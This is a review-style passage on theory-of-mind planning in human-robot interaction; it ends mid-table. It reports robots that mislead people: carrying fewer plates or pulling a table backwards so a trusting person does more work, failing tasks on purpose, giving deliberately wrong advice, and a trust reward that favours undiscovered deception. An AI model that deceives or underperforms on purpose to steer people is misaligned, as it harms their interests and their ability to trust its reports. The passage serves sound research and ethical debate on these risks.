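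Experiments with people suggest that a few levels are enough. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reasoned to the end, they would pick 0, but in experiments the average is typically between 20 and 35. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) explains this by assuming that players take different numbers of reasoning steps. Step-0 players pick at random, so their picks average 50. A step-1 player expects everyone else to do that and picks 33. A step-2 player expects a mixture of step-0 and step-1 players and, if the average player takes 1.5 steps, picks about 27. An average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games.

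These people played against other people, often only once. When the same group repeats the number game, its average guess moves close to 0. Someone who has lived with a robot for a year may likewise anticipate its actions better than a model fitted to first meetings would predict.

A designer can sometimes show that adding more levels of reasoning would not improve the result. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a robot and a person share a goal that only the person knows. The hierarchy consists of a person who acts as if alone, a robot that infers the goal from that person's actions, a person who chooses actions with that robot's inference in mind, and a robot that interprets those actions accordingly. Lazarski and Fisac prove that stopping there gives the best possible result if, for every goal, the person has an action that points to that goal alone and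 does not reduce task performance. Their example, in which a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes, meets this condition. They note that one round is not enough in general.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi built a more general framework, in which the state, or description of the situation, includes models of the other agent as well as physical facts. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent cannot see the state and has to hold a belief about it. In their interactive version, the agent also has beliefs about the other agent's preferences and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent. Because a computer can only approximate the answer when this nesting is unlimited, they define a version with a finite number of levels.

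Even a finite version takes a lot of computation to solve. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses the framework to track second-order beliefs but does not solve the planning problem. In the study, people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When this estimate differed enough from what it actually knew, it told the teacher which rule they seemed to be teaching and which alternative it had not yet ruled out. In an analysis of 30 participants, this feedback made the cards that teachers chose significantly more informative.

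### Four models of a person who doesn't know the robot's goal

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) compare several of these cut-offs in one setting. The robot knows its own goal and the person's, which may differ, while the person knows only their own. The person starts with a probability distribution over the robot's possible goals and updates it as they watch the robot act. The robot attributes a perspective to the person and, in the paper's words, "solves for optimal responses given this human perspective".

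Write θᵣ for the robot's true goal, θ for any goal it might have, and *b* for the person's belief about which it is. The robot's own problem is the same under all four human models:

robot's plan = argmax over *u*ᵣ of *R*ᵣ(*u*ᵣ, *u*ₕ), with rewards set by θᵣ

The models differ in how the person arrives at *u*ₕ, particularly in which robot plan the person thinks they are responding to. Here, *N*(θ) denotes the plan a robot with goal θ would follow in the Nash equilibrium if the person already knew its goal. *B*(θ) denotes the plan it would follow if it knew that the person was unsure of its goal and was reasoning about why it acted as it did.

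| Human model | The person chooses *u*ₕ to maximise |
|---|---|
| Nash | *R*ₕ(*N*(θᵣ), *u*ₕ) |
| Optimistic | *R*ₕ(*N*(θ̃), *u*ₕ), where the robot picks θ̃ |
| Bayesian | the average of *R*ₕ(*B*(θ), *u*ₕ), with θ drawn from *b* |
| Trusting | the average of *R*ₕ(*N*(θ), *u*ₕ), with θ drawn from *b* |

Suppose the person has asked a robot to fetch two plates, and it comes back with one.

A person who fits the **Nash** model learns nothing from this because they already know how strongly the robot is set to avoid carrying plates. Losey and Sadigh call a robot that uses this model conservative, since it never tries to exploit the person's uncertainty. The model is false in their setting because the person does not know the robot's goal.

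The **optimistic** model is the other extreme. The robot assumes it can teach the person any goal, θ̃, and chooses the one that leads the person to act in the way that suits the robot best. The model leaves out how the person would come to believe in that goal, so the robot doesn't need to act convincingly.

In the **Bayesian** model, the person is fully rational and knows that the robot is taking their uncertainty into account. When they see the single plate, they consider which robots would bring just one, knowing that the person will draw conclusions from it. These include a robot that could easily carry two but would like some help. To know what each robot would do, the person needs *B*(θ), but *B*(θ) is itself a best response to the person, so the robot's behaviour and the person's response have to be worked out together, as an equilibrium.

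The **trusting** person is unsure of the robot's goal and learns about it from the robot's actions, but assumes that the robot isn't choosing those actions to influence them. When it brings one plate, they face an easier question, which is what kind of robot would do that if it weren't trying to influence them. "Trusting" here refers only to this assumption and doesn't imply that the person likes the robot or relies on it.

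Losey and Sadigh propose the trusting model because real people are not completely rational, and because it is simpler than the Bayesian one. The robot reasons about a person who reasons about a robot, and the regress stops there because that imagined robot doesn't consider the person's uncertainty. The person's plan therefore depends on *N*(θ), which the robot can calculate in advance, so the trusting model avoids the circularity of the Bayesian one.

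### From two players to one

With the circle gone, the robot no longer has to treat the person as a second player. Losey and Sadigh show that the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with one decision-maker, the robot. They build it as follows:

1. **State.** The state contains the physical situation, the person's goal, and the person's current belief *b* about the robot's goal.
2. **Prediction.** For each goal the robot might have, it calculates the plan *N*(θ). It then finds the person's best plan against the average of these, weighted by *b*, and takes the action that plan gives for the current step.
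3. **Transition.** The actions of both change the physical situation. The person's goal stays the same. The person's belief changes too, because they learn from what the robot has just done.
4. **Reward.** The robot receives its own reward and looks for the policy that makes the total as large as possible.

The person's action is now a fixed function of the state, so the robot can treat the human model as part of the environment. Standard methods for solving Markov decision processes can then find the robot's best response.

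Because the state includes the person's belief *b*, which the robot's action changes and which determines what the person does next, a robot that plans ahead will choose an action for its effect on the belief whenever doing so increases its reward. It may therefore communicate or mislead without being programmed to do either, even though its reward does not include the person's belief. Losey and Sadigh call the interaction underactuated, a control engineering term meaning that the robot directly controls only part of the system and has to move the rest indirectly. Dragan uses the same word for the robot with the mug, although that robot changes only what is comfortable for the person's hand, not what the person thinks.

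The method requires the robot to know the person's goal and exact belief, both of which the robots in the previous section had to infer from behaviour. If the person looked away while the robot was acting, the *b* in the robot's state is wrong, and every later prediction starts from it. Accounting for uncertainty about *b* would make the problem partially observable, which is much harder to solve. The model also assumes that the way a person learns is fixed, but this may change as they get used to a robot.

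The other difficulty is computation, because the robot still needs to find a Nash equilibrium for every goal the person thinks it might have. Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that this quickly becomes infeasible when there are many possible states and actions. As a next step, they suggest modelling the person more simply, as "trusting but myopic".

### One plate or two

Their worked example is small enough to solve by hand. A robot and a person are setting a table and have two steps in which to do it. In each step, either of them can bring zero, one or two plates. At the end, each receives 1 point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Carrying has a cost, which grows with the square of the load:

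cost of carrying *n* plates in one step = *c* × *n*²

The number *c* is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person, so carrying two plates in one step gives the robot a penalty of 0.8 and the person a penalty of 1. An infinite penalty stops them from both carrying plates in the same step. Both want a full table, but each would prefer the other to do the work. The person doesn't know the robot's *c*, which serves as the goal θᵣ.

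**What a single plate tells a trusting person.** Consider a robot that is doing the carrying and isn't trying to influence anyone. In each step, it gains 0 from bringing no plates, 1 − *c* from bringing one, and 2 − 4*c* from bringing two. It prefers two plates to one if

2 − 4*c* > 1 − *c*, which means *c* < 1/3

and one plate to none if

1 − *c* > 0, which means *c* < 1.

Such a robot brings two plates if its cost is below 1/3, one if its cost is between 1/3 and 1, and none if its cost is above 1. A trusting person who sees one plate therefore concludes that the cost is between 1/3 and 1. If they first thought every value from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, their average estimate is now 2/3, the middle of the new range. The true cost, 0.2, is outside this range, so the person has ruled it out.

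**What each plan earns.** When both costs are below 1/3, either of them could sensibly do the carrying, and the game has more than one equilibrium. Losey and Sadigh assume the one in which the robot carries. Under the Nash model, it brings two plates in each step and the person brings none:

robot: 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4

person: 4

Under the trusting model, the robot brings one plate and then stops. The person waits during the first step, sees the single plate, decides that carrying is hard for the robot, and brings two plates in the second step:

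robot: 3 − 0.2 = 2.8

person: 3 − 1 = 2

The robot gains 0.4 points by bringing less than it easily could. The person loses 2 points, and the table is one plate short.

Part of this result depends on the assumption that the person and the robot always settle on the same equilibrium. With a cost of 0.25, the person gains 1 point in the second step by bringing two plates, but would also gain 1 point by resting while the robot fetched one more plate. A person who expected the robot to keep fetching one plate per step would have no reason to take over.

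An optimistic robot expects to persuade the person from the outset that its cost is above 1. It brings nothing and expects the person to carry two plates in both steps, which would give the robot 4 points and the person 2. A trusting person would instead wait in the first step and learn from what they see, so a robot that brought nothing would end up with two plates on the table and 2 points. Bringing one plate is better for the robot, since the plate counts towards the total and the robot still appears to be struggling.

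A Bayesian person knows that a robot might bring one plate as a tactic. If the tactic works, a robot with cost *c* ends up with 3 − *c*, compared with 4 − 8*c* for carrying everything itself. The tactic is better if

3 − *c* > 4 − 8*c*, which means *c* > 1/7.

From the single plate, this person can infer only that the cost is between 1/7 and 1, so their average estimate is 4/7. That is lower than the trusting person's 2/3 but still above 1/3, and they still bring two plates. A person who recognizes the tactic can still go along with it if they were unsure enough about the robot to begin with.

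Losey and Sadigh repeat the calculation for a person who already expects the robot's cost to be low, using a starting distribution concentrated on small values. Carrying one plate no longer persuades the Bayesian person that the cost is above 1/3, so the robot gives up the tactic and carries everything. The trusting person still takes the single plate at face value.

| Human model | What the person expects at the start | Robot brings | Person brings | Person's average estimate of the robot's cost | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
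|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | knows the cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | whatever the robot chooses | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | above 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayesian | any cost from 0 to 1.5 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 4/7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | any cost from 0 to 1.5 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2/3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Bayesian | probably a low cost | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 4 |
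| Trusting | probably a low cost | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2 |

The last two rows show most clearly how trust reduces the person's reward. The robot, the task and the starting expectations are the same in both, but the trusting person ends up with half as much reward as the other person.

Only a robot with a cost between 1/7 and 1/3 gains by misleading the trusting person. The robot in the example, with a cost of 0.2, is in this range. A robot with a cost between 1/3 and 1 would bring one plate anyway, so the person's conclusion about it is correct. A robot with a cost below 1/7 does better by carrying everything.

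### If the person does not learn from the signal

Every reward in the table depends on the assumption that the person fits the human model. Losey and Sadigh use simulations of a different task to test what happens when the person doesn't fit, but the plate example can also show this. The calculations from here on extend their example and do not come from their paper.

Suppose the person was looking at their phone when the robot came in, or has owned the robot for years and knows it can carry two plates. They draw no conclusion from the single plate and keep waiting for the robot to do the work. The robot expects them to take over, so it brings nothing in the second step. Only one plate reaches the table, and the robot earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points instead of the 2.4 it would have earned by carrying everything.

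Let *p* be the probability that the person is trusting, and suppose that otherwise they do not learn. The plan "one plate, then none" has an expected reward of

2.8 × *p* + 0.8 × (1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 2*p*

which is more than 2.4 only if *p* is above 0.8. The robot stands to gain 0.4 points if it is right about the person and to lose 1.6 if it is wrong, so it needs odds of better than four to one. This compares only the two plans, and other plans might do better when the robot is unsure. The robot in the original example does not make the comparison at all. Its human model contains one kind of person, which amounts to setting *p* to 1.

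The required probability depends on how much the robot minds carrying. For a robot with cost *c*, the same steps give

*p* > (3 − 7*c*) / 2

A robot with a cost of 0.3 needs only a 45% chance that the person is trusting, because it gives up less by not carrying. At a cost of 1/7, the robot would have to be certain that the person is trusting.

A longer task reduces the loss from this mistake, provided the robot watches what the person does. With a third step, it could see whether the person brought anything in the second and go back to work if they did not. Signalling would then give the robot 4.8 points with a trusting person and 2 with one who does not learn, compared with 3.6 for carrying everything. The probability that the person is trusting would then need to be only about 57% for signalling to match carrying everything.

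These thresholds are based only on the robot's reward. In the two-step version, the person receives 4 points when the robot carries everything, 2 when the signal works and 1 when it fails. The signal therefore leaves the person worse off whatever the value of *p*, and a robot with the same reward function as the person would never send it.

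## When does planning around a person's trust lead a robot to mislead them?

A robot that plans around a person's trust will mislead them when a false belief would make them do something that serves the robot's goal, and when the robot gains more from that belief than it loses by creating it, as in the plate example. Losey and Sadigh extended the idea in a simulation and then in a small study with people. Later projects found related behaviour in robots that have exactly the same goal as their human partner.

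### Pulling a table away from the goal

In the simulation, a person and a robot push a table along a straight line and have ten seconds to bring it to a goal. Each tries to keep their own cost low:

robot's cost = final error + θᵣ × robot's effort

person's cost = final error + θₕ × person's effort

The final error grows with the table's distance from the goal and with its speed at the end. On average, θᵣ is 5 and θₕ is 1, so the same push is penalised five times as heavily for the robot as for the person. The person doesn't know this and first estimates θᵣ at about 0.1, so they expect the robot to do most of the pushing. They compare the robot's pushes with the ones they expected and adjust their estimate to account for the difference. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each adjustment.

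Robots that planned with the Nash and optimistic models always pushed towards the goal. The robot with the trusting model began by pulling the table away from it. A trusting person took this as a sign that the robot cared a great deal about saving effort, so they did more of the pushing. The robot used more effort in total than the other two, but its overall cost was lower because the table ended up closer to the goal. The person's cost was lower too.

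In the plate example, by contrast, the signal lowered the person's score by 2 points. The starting estimate probably explains the difference. Someone who thinks θᵣ is 0.1 when it is about 5 holds back and waits for help that isn't coming. Losey and Sadigh describe the backward pull as misleading because it suggests that the robot has no interest in the goal, but it also corrected a serious mistake about how much work the robot was willing to do. Losey and Sadigh had picked the starting values to produce that mistake, and a person with an accurate estimate would have had less to gain.

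Losey and Sadigh then replaced the learner with simulated people who did not fit the model. One never changed their estimate, and another expected the robot to keep repeating its last action. With these partners, the trust-based robot could do worse than the two simpler ones, because it spent effort moving the table the wrong way and the person did not draw the intended conclusion.

The damage was smaller when the robot assumed a faster learner. The robot uses the assumed learning rate to decide how much to pull, and a fast learner needs less convincing. Suppose it expects to need four units of pull to persuade a slow learner and one to persuade a fast learner. If the person in fact learns nothing, the robot wastes four units under the first assumption and one under the second. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend that a robot start by assuming a high learning rate when it is unsure about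 someone's trust. However, if the person does learn, but slowly, the robot may stop signalling before they have understood.

### Unbalancing a pendulum

In the study with people, ten volunteers aged 18 to 29 used a keyboard to move a cart on a screen and keep a pole balanced on it. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. In five trials it always pushed to correct the pole's lean, and in the other five it made the lean worse at the start to get the person to take over. Half the volunteers did the trials with the unbalancing robot first.

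Participants worked the controls for a significantly larger share of the time with the unbalancing robot, and the pole stayed upright for significantly less time. The robot's objective included both the person's involvement and the pole's balance, so it could accept worse balance in exchange for more human effort.

| Survey topic (7-point scale) | Robot that always helped | Robot that unbalanced the pole |
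|---|---|---|
| I understood what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| The robot wanted the pole upright | 5.60 | 3.45 |
| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 |

The drop from 5.60 to 3.45 is the clearest evidence that the robot misled people, since it did want the pole upright. But the score averages two questions, one of which asked whether the robot had a different objective from the participant's. Anyone who answered yes was partly right, because the robot also wanted them to do the work. People changed their minds about the robot's goal, but the difference in how well they felt they understood it was not significant, so asking users whether they understand a robot is a poor way to find out if it has misled them.

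Losey and Sadigh wrote this strategy by hand, as a simple rule inspired by the trusting model that made the robot push in the direction of the lean at the start. The study therefore shows how people respond to such behaviour, but not that a planner would choose it. It also cannot separate the effect of people's beliefs from the effect of the task, because a falling pole needs more correction whatever people think of the robot.

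### Withholding information from a teammate

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) shows that a robot may have a reason to hide what it can do even when it has the same reward function as the person. In the paper's setting, the robot has a "type", which is some fact about itself that only it knows. A robot is **opaque** if the person ends up with the same belief about its type whichever type it really is. It is fully opaque if this holds whatever the person does, and rationally opaque if it holds as long as the person acts optimally.

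In their smallest example, a person and a robot move together along a line from 0 to 2. Ending at the block at 0 earns the team 1 point, and ending at the block at 2 earns 2 points. In each of five steps, the person can move 0.2 in either direction or stay put, and the robot moves 0.1. A "capable" robot can go left or right, while a "confused" robot can only go left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

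Suppose they start at 0.6. If the person knew the robot was capable, the two could cover 1.5 together and reach the far block. In the optimal solution, both types go left and the team settles for the near block, although it would seem sensible for a capable robot to move right and show what it can do. The person ends up certain that the robot is confused, even when it is capable. This certainty is a mistake, because someone who knew that both types go left would learn nothing from seeing it and would stay at 20%.

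The person in this example learns gradually, so one step to the right would not convince them, and several steps would leave too little time to reach the far block. A calculation that isn't in the paper shows how much depends on this. Imagine a person who could recognize a capable robot from a single step. They could move right once and watch what the robot did. With a capable robot, the team would be at 0.9 and could still reach 2 in the remaining four steps. With a confused robot, they would be at 0.7 and could still get back to 0. The expected reward is

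0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

compared with 1 for going left from the start, so the capable robot should now reveal itself. With only four steps in total, the far block would be out of reach from 0.6, and the robot would again have no reason to.

From a start at 1.0, the robot is rationally opaque but not fully opaque. If the person acts optimally, both types of robot go left. If the person unexpectedly moves right, the capable robot also turns right, and the person ends up 40% sure that it is capable.

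In simulations of this task and of a robot arm, Sagheb and colleagues found that opacity was optimal from fewer starting positions when interactions were longer and when people learned faster. Opacity was optimal more often when people forgot what they had learned after each step.

They then tested the idea on 43 participants. Thirty people took part online, sharing control of a simulated car for three steps at a time while passing, turning or parking. Another 13 took turns with a real robot arm to build towers of six blocks. The team gained points when the person and the robot picked the same size of block and lost points when they didn't, with a small bonus for each taller block. The capable robot could lift any block, while the confused one could lift only the small blocks. For comparison, they also tested a "transparent" robot, which earned a bonus for actions that revealed its type.

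Both groups scored significantly higher with the opaque robot. The people building towers correctly guessed the opaque robot's type 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and the transparent robot's type 75% of the time. Neither group clearly preferred one robot to the other.

Predictability and lost points may explain the tower result better than hiding information does. The opaque robot picked the same block whatever its type, so people could predict its next move without knowing what it could do. The transparent robot's choice depended on its type, which people first had to work out. It could reveal its type only through the blocks it picked, and those choices lost points. A robot that told people at the start that it could lift only small blocks would have avoided this loss, but the experiment did not include one.

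### Failing on purpose

In Losey and Sadigh's model, trust is an assumption about the robot's motives. Other researchers use the word to mean a person's confidence that the robot will succeed, and have the robot estimate this confidence and try to change it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a planner that does this for a robot that clears a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person can let it continue or take the object themselves.

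| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle (three of them) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The planner treats trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to answers from 222 people online, who watched a robot succeed or fail and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell further among people who had trusted the robot more. Those people were also less likely to step in, especially to save the wine glass.

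When the robot could lift everything, the trust-aware robot moved the bottles first, to build trust, and the glass last. A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most, and people often stopped it. In tests with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory, the trust-aware robot earned significantly more. In the laboratory, people also stepped in to take the glass from it 71% less often. The trust-aware robot influenced people without deceiving them, because it could carry the glass.

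The planner behaved differently when Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, allowed it to fail deliberately, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. Letting the robot try the glass then had an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the team did much better if the person took over. The planner first had the robot reach for the can to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, their trust was already low enough that they were likely to take the glass too. If they let the robot continue, it then failed with the bottles on purpose so that they would take the glass. Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass.

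The person correctly concludes that they shouldn't leave the glass to the robot, but they do so from evidence the robot has faked. They may also wrongly conclude that it can't lift a bottle. The planner can't represent this mistake because it uses a single number for trust in everything the robot does. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, and Losey and Sadigh make a similar assumption in their trusting model.

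No participant interacted with the robot that failed on purpose. In 10,000 simulated runs, it scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to keep trust as high as possible. It also had few honest options, because the rules required it to reach for every object in turn and the arm could not speak. A robot with a voice could ask the person to take the glass.

### Giving wrong advice to someone who will reject it

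In Chen and colleagues' work, a person with low trust takes over from the robot. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, asked what a robot would do if it expected distrustful people to respond differently. Their simulated robot scouts a series of 15 buildings for threats and advises its human teammate whether to put on heavy protective gear before going in. In the disuse model, a person who distrusts the robot ignores its advice and uses their own judgement. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what it advises.

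A robot that planned with the disuse model gave honest advice. With the reverse psychology model, it gave distrustful people the wrong advice so that they would do the right thing. Low trust was then almost as useful to the robot as high trust. It was also quicker to reach, because a failure changed trust twice as much as a success. When trust was near the middle of the scale, the robot sometimes gave bad advice just to lower it.

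Whether the robot misled its teammate therefore depended on the designers' assumption about how people respond to a robot they distrust. The scores below are averages over 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot was accurate and the person's trust started at 0.33 out of 1. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the robot assumes a distrustful person does | What they really do | Score | Final trust |
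|---|---|---|---|
| the opposite | the opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| the opposite | use their own judgement | −809 | 0.22 |
| use their own judgement | use their own judgement | −711 | 0.48 |
| use their own judgement | the opposite | −878 | 0.48 |

Both mistakes are serious, but the manipulative robot also leaves the person with less than half as much trust. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research to support the reverse psychology model, but they didn't test either model on people. The robot's assumption made much less difference when the person's trust started at 0.67.

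The remedy was to give the robot a bonus for actions that raise trust, with the largest bonuses early in the mission. This made the robot honest in most situations, even when trust was slightly below the midpoint. At the last building it went back to manipulating distrustful people, because there were no future interactions in which their trust would help it.

In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) tried a similar remedy in a simulated version of the card game Cheat. An opponent puts cards face down and says what they are, and the robot advises its human teammate whether to challenge. The robot secretly knows whether the opponent is lying. If the teammate distrusts it, the robot can get them to challenge by advising against it, or stop them by recommending it. The teammate can find out that the advice was wrong only if they challenge, because a challenge turns the cards over.

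Yu and colleagues trained three policies with different rewards and counted how often each one successfully used reverse psychology:

| What the reward includes | Opponent was cheating, so the trick could come to light | Opponent was honest, so the trick stayed hidden | Accuracy when trust was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| team performance only | 3,484 | 454 | 0.73 |
| performance and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 0.54 |
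| performance, plus trust while trust is low (ToP-ToM) | 192 | 1,468 | 0.42 |

Accuracy here means how often the teammate judged the opponent correctly. The raw counts also depend on how often trust was low under each policy, so they allow only a rough comparison.

Yu and colleagues see ToP-ToM as a good balance between trust and performance because it avoids the deceptions that would destroy trust. But it also used hidden deception more than three times as often as the policy with no trust reward. People lose trust in a robot when they discover a deception, so a reward for trust gives the robot an incentive to avoid discovery, which it can do by deceiving them only when they won't find out. An AI system that learns from human approval can have the same incentive. The trade-off was also a poor one in this game, because when trust was low, random advice was more accurate (0.53) than ToP-ToM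 (0.42). Yu and colleagues plan to bring in human participants.

### Is it acceptable to mislead people for their benefit?

Losey and Sadigh defend their approach with the example of rehabilitation, where robots often help too much. A patient regaining the use of an arm has to do the exercises themselves, and a robot that appears less willing to help could get them to try harder. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, give similar examples, such as a teaching robot whose deliberate mistakes help pupils learn. Their review of 16 experiments on robots that deceive people found effects ranging from lost trust to better engagement and performance. It excluded deception that nobody programmed, so it offers little guidance on planners that arrive at deception by themselves.

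The objection is that users end up with false beliefs they never agreed to. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that we should understand robot deception by its effects on the person deceived. He is especially concerned about the long term, because cooperation depends on trust and widespread deception by robots could weaken it. On this view, it matters that participants in the pendulum study came away with a wrong idea of the robot, even if the extra effort had been good for them.

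The evidence for a benefit is still limited. The pendulum study measured effort over a few short trials, and more effort on a keyboard task is weak evidence that a patient would recover better. Losey and Sadigh also didn't include a robot that openly reduced its help or asked the person to take over. If either approach worked as well, there would be little reason to mislead patients.

People may also find out that a robot has misled them. In Progressive Charlestown's *Forgive or forget* (2023), the researcher Rogers says that in all of the team's earlier work, people who learned that a robot had lied to them lost trust in it, even if the lie was meant to help them. A patient who needs months of exercises has many chances to discover the trick, and would then have a reason to stop following the robot's advice.

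One answer to the objection is to ask for consent in advance. A patient could agree to a course of treatment in which the robot sometimes holds back, without knowing when. But such a warning may reduce trust. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) reports an experiment on displays that vehicles use to communicate with people outside them. Participants who knew that the display might deceive them trusted it significantly less, whether or not it did. Still, a warning need not make the tactic useless, since the Bayesian person in the plate example knew about the tactic and could still end up helping.

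Public opinion seems to depend heavily on the kind of deception. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three stories and asked them to rate the robot's behaviour from −100 (disapprove) to 100 (approve). A care robot that told a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her dead husband would be home soon scored 22.7 on average. A cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest in a rented house scored −74.6.

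The third story is close to the trick with the plates. A robot in a shop is helping a colleague carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything. The colleague tells it to stop and finds someone else to help. This scored −39.3. People who defended the robot in the Alzheimer's story mostly said that it had spared the woman pain, but almost nobody could point to a similar benefit in the couch story. The stories differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the difference in scores, and the participants were judging a deception aimed at someone else. A rehabilitation robot would fall somewhere between the two because it would pretend to be less willing or able than it is, like the shop robot, but would do so for the patient's benefit.

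Researchers are still looking for designs that would satisfy both sides. The TED_HRI Workshop's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026) calls for deceptive behaviour that respects people's autonomy and well-being, especially those of patients, children and older people, who are also the groups from whom consent is hardest to obtain. Most patients exercising an injured arm could consent, but the woman in the Alzheimer's story could not have done so when she asked about her husband.

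## Is a flawed theory of mind better than none?

A robot that models someone's beliefs and goals can get them wrong, as the plate-carrying robot does when the person draws no conclusion from a single plate. Designers can avoid such mistakes by leaving beliefs and goals out of the model, which they can do in two main ways.

A **black-box predictor** is a model fitted to behaviour data that predicts what people do without attributing beliefs or goals to them. The robot still uses these predictions to plan. In Ana's kitchen, it might have learned from months of recordings that people who walk to the cupboard during a phone call usually open it. **Model-free learning** also omits the prediction of what people do. The robot tries speaking and staying silent, and gradually learns a policy for when to speak from the rewards it receives.

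Either method can pick up habits that no designer thought to write down, such as Ana's trips for tea. The drawback appears in new situations. Suppose the flatmate moves the coffee to the fridge for the first time. A robot that attributes a belief to Ana still predicts that she will look where she last saw it. A black-box predictor has no recordings with coffee in the fridge, so its prediction could be anything.

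Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, presents this as a choice of inductive bias, the assumptions a learner starts with before seeing any data. People follow only a small share of all possible policies. Assuming that people have goals narrows the search, so the robot needs less data, but it may exclude some of what people do.

### Merging ahead of another car

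Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), compared the approaches in a simulated driving task. They simulated the human driver too, partly because letting robots fail around real people is expensive and dangerous. Simulation also let them control exactly how the driver differed from the robot's model.

The robot's car is in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. The human driver is behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot can let the human pass and then merge into the left lane behind them, or merge in front and rely on the human to slow down. Merging in front earns more reward because the robot loses less time.

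The simulated driver gets reward for moving forward and penalties for coming close to the other car, straying from the centre of the lane, leaving the road, and accelerating or turning too sharply. The driver plans five steps ahead. The theory-of-mind robot assumes that the driver cares about these things, but learns how much weight the driver gives to each through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

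The robot predicts the driver by solving the inner half of the nested problem described earlier. To avoid the infinite regress, it assumes that the driver knows what it will do over the next few steps and chooses their own best plan in reply. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption. Both cars replan after every step.

| Method | What the robot learns | Where the data comes from |
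|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | the weights in the driver's reward function | watching the driver near a car that moves at constant speed |
| Black box, observation only | a neural network that predicts the driver's plan | the same observations |
| Black box, own experience | the same kind of network | the robot's own drives, with retraining after each round |
| Black box, ideal exploration | the same kind of network | its own drives, plus drives by a robot that already follows the best policy |
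| Model-free | a policy for the robot | the robot's own trial and error |

The theory-of-mind and black-box robots began with data from a human driving alone. From this they learned basics such as keeping to a lane, but nothing about how drivers respond to another car.

### What happened when the model was right

The theory-of-mind robot tried to merge in front of a human driver before it had any data on how drivers respond to other cars. Its model already included a penalty for coming close to another car, so it predicted that the driver would slow down if the robot pulled in ahead. The black-box predictor had been trained only on data from people driving alone. Its predictions barely changed with the robot's plan, so the robot using it predicted that the driver would keep going and planned to merge behind them.

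More observations improved the theory-of-mind robot's driving but not the black-box robot's. In the recordings, the other car affected the driver only mildly, and the black-box robot's network could not predict from this how the driver would respond to a car cutting in. The theory-of-mind robot could, because its model of the driver uses the same penalty term at any distance, and the penalty grows as the cars get closer.

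Letting the black-box robot learn from its own drives did not help either. It did not predict that drivers would make room, so it never merged in front of one and never collected the data that would have corrected its prediction. Only the version with ideal exploration improved. Swamy and colleagues report that it needed about ten times as much data to match the theory-of-mind robot's performance, but that on average it waited for the driver to pass, so it may not have learned to merge in front reliably.

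The model-free robot needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and never came close to their performance. It was at a disadvantage because, unlike the others, it had to learn how its car would respond to the controls. Its learning method also added random noise to the controls in a task that called for precise steering.

The comparison favoured theory of mind because the designers had told the theory-of-mind robot exactly what the driver cared about, including avoiding collisions, the most important fact in this task. Swamy and colleagues say that with a different starting point, and with data that showed no influence between the cars, this robot would have done as badly as the black-box ones.

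### Eight drivers who break the assumptions

The team then changed the simulated driver so that the robot's model was wrong.

| Driver | How they differ from the robot's model |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | sees other cars only within a pair of 45° cones, not all around |
| Short planning horizon | plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Overcautious | swerves out of the lane if the robot angles even slightly towards it |
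| Different sense of distance | minds a car in their own lane more than one alongside |
| Weaker controls | has half the limits on acceleration and turning |
| Protective of blind spots | avoids having another car in their blind spot |
| Panicking | has weaker controls and stops at once if a car is less than two car lengths behind |
| Aggressive | tries to be just in front of the robot's car |

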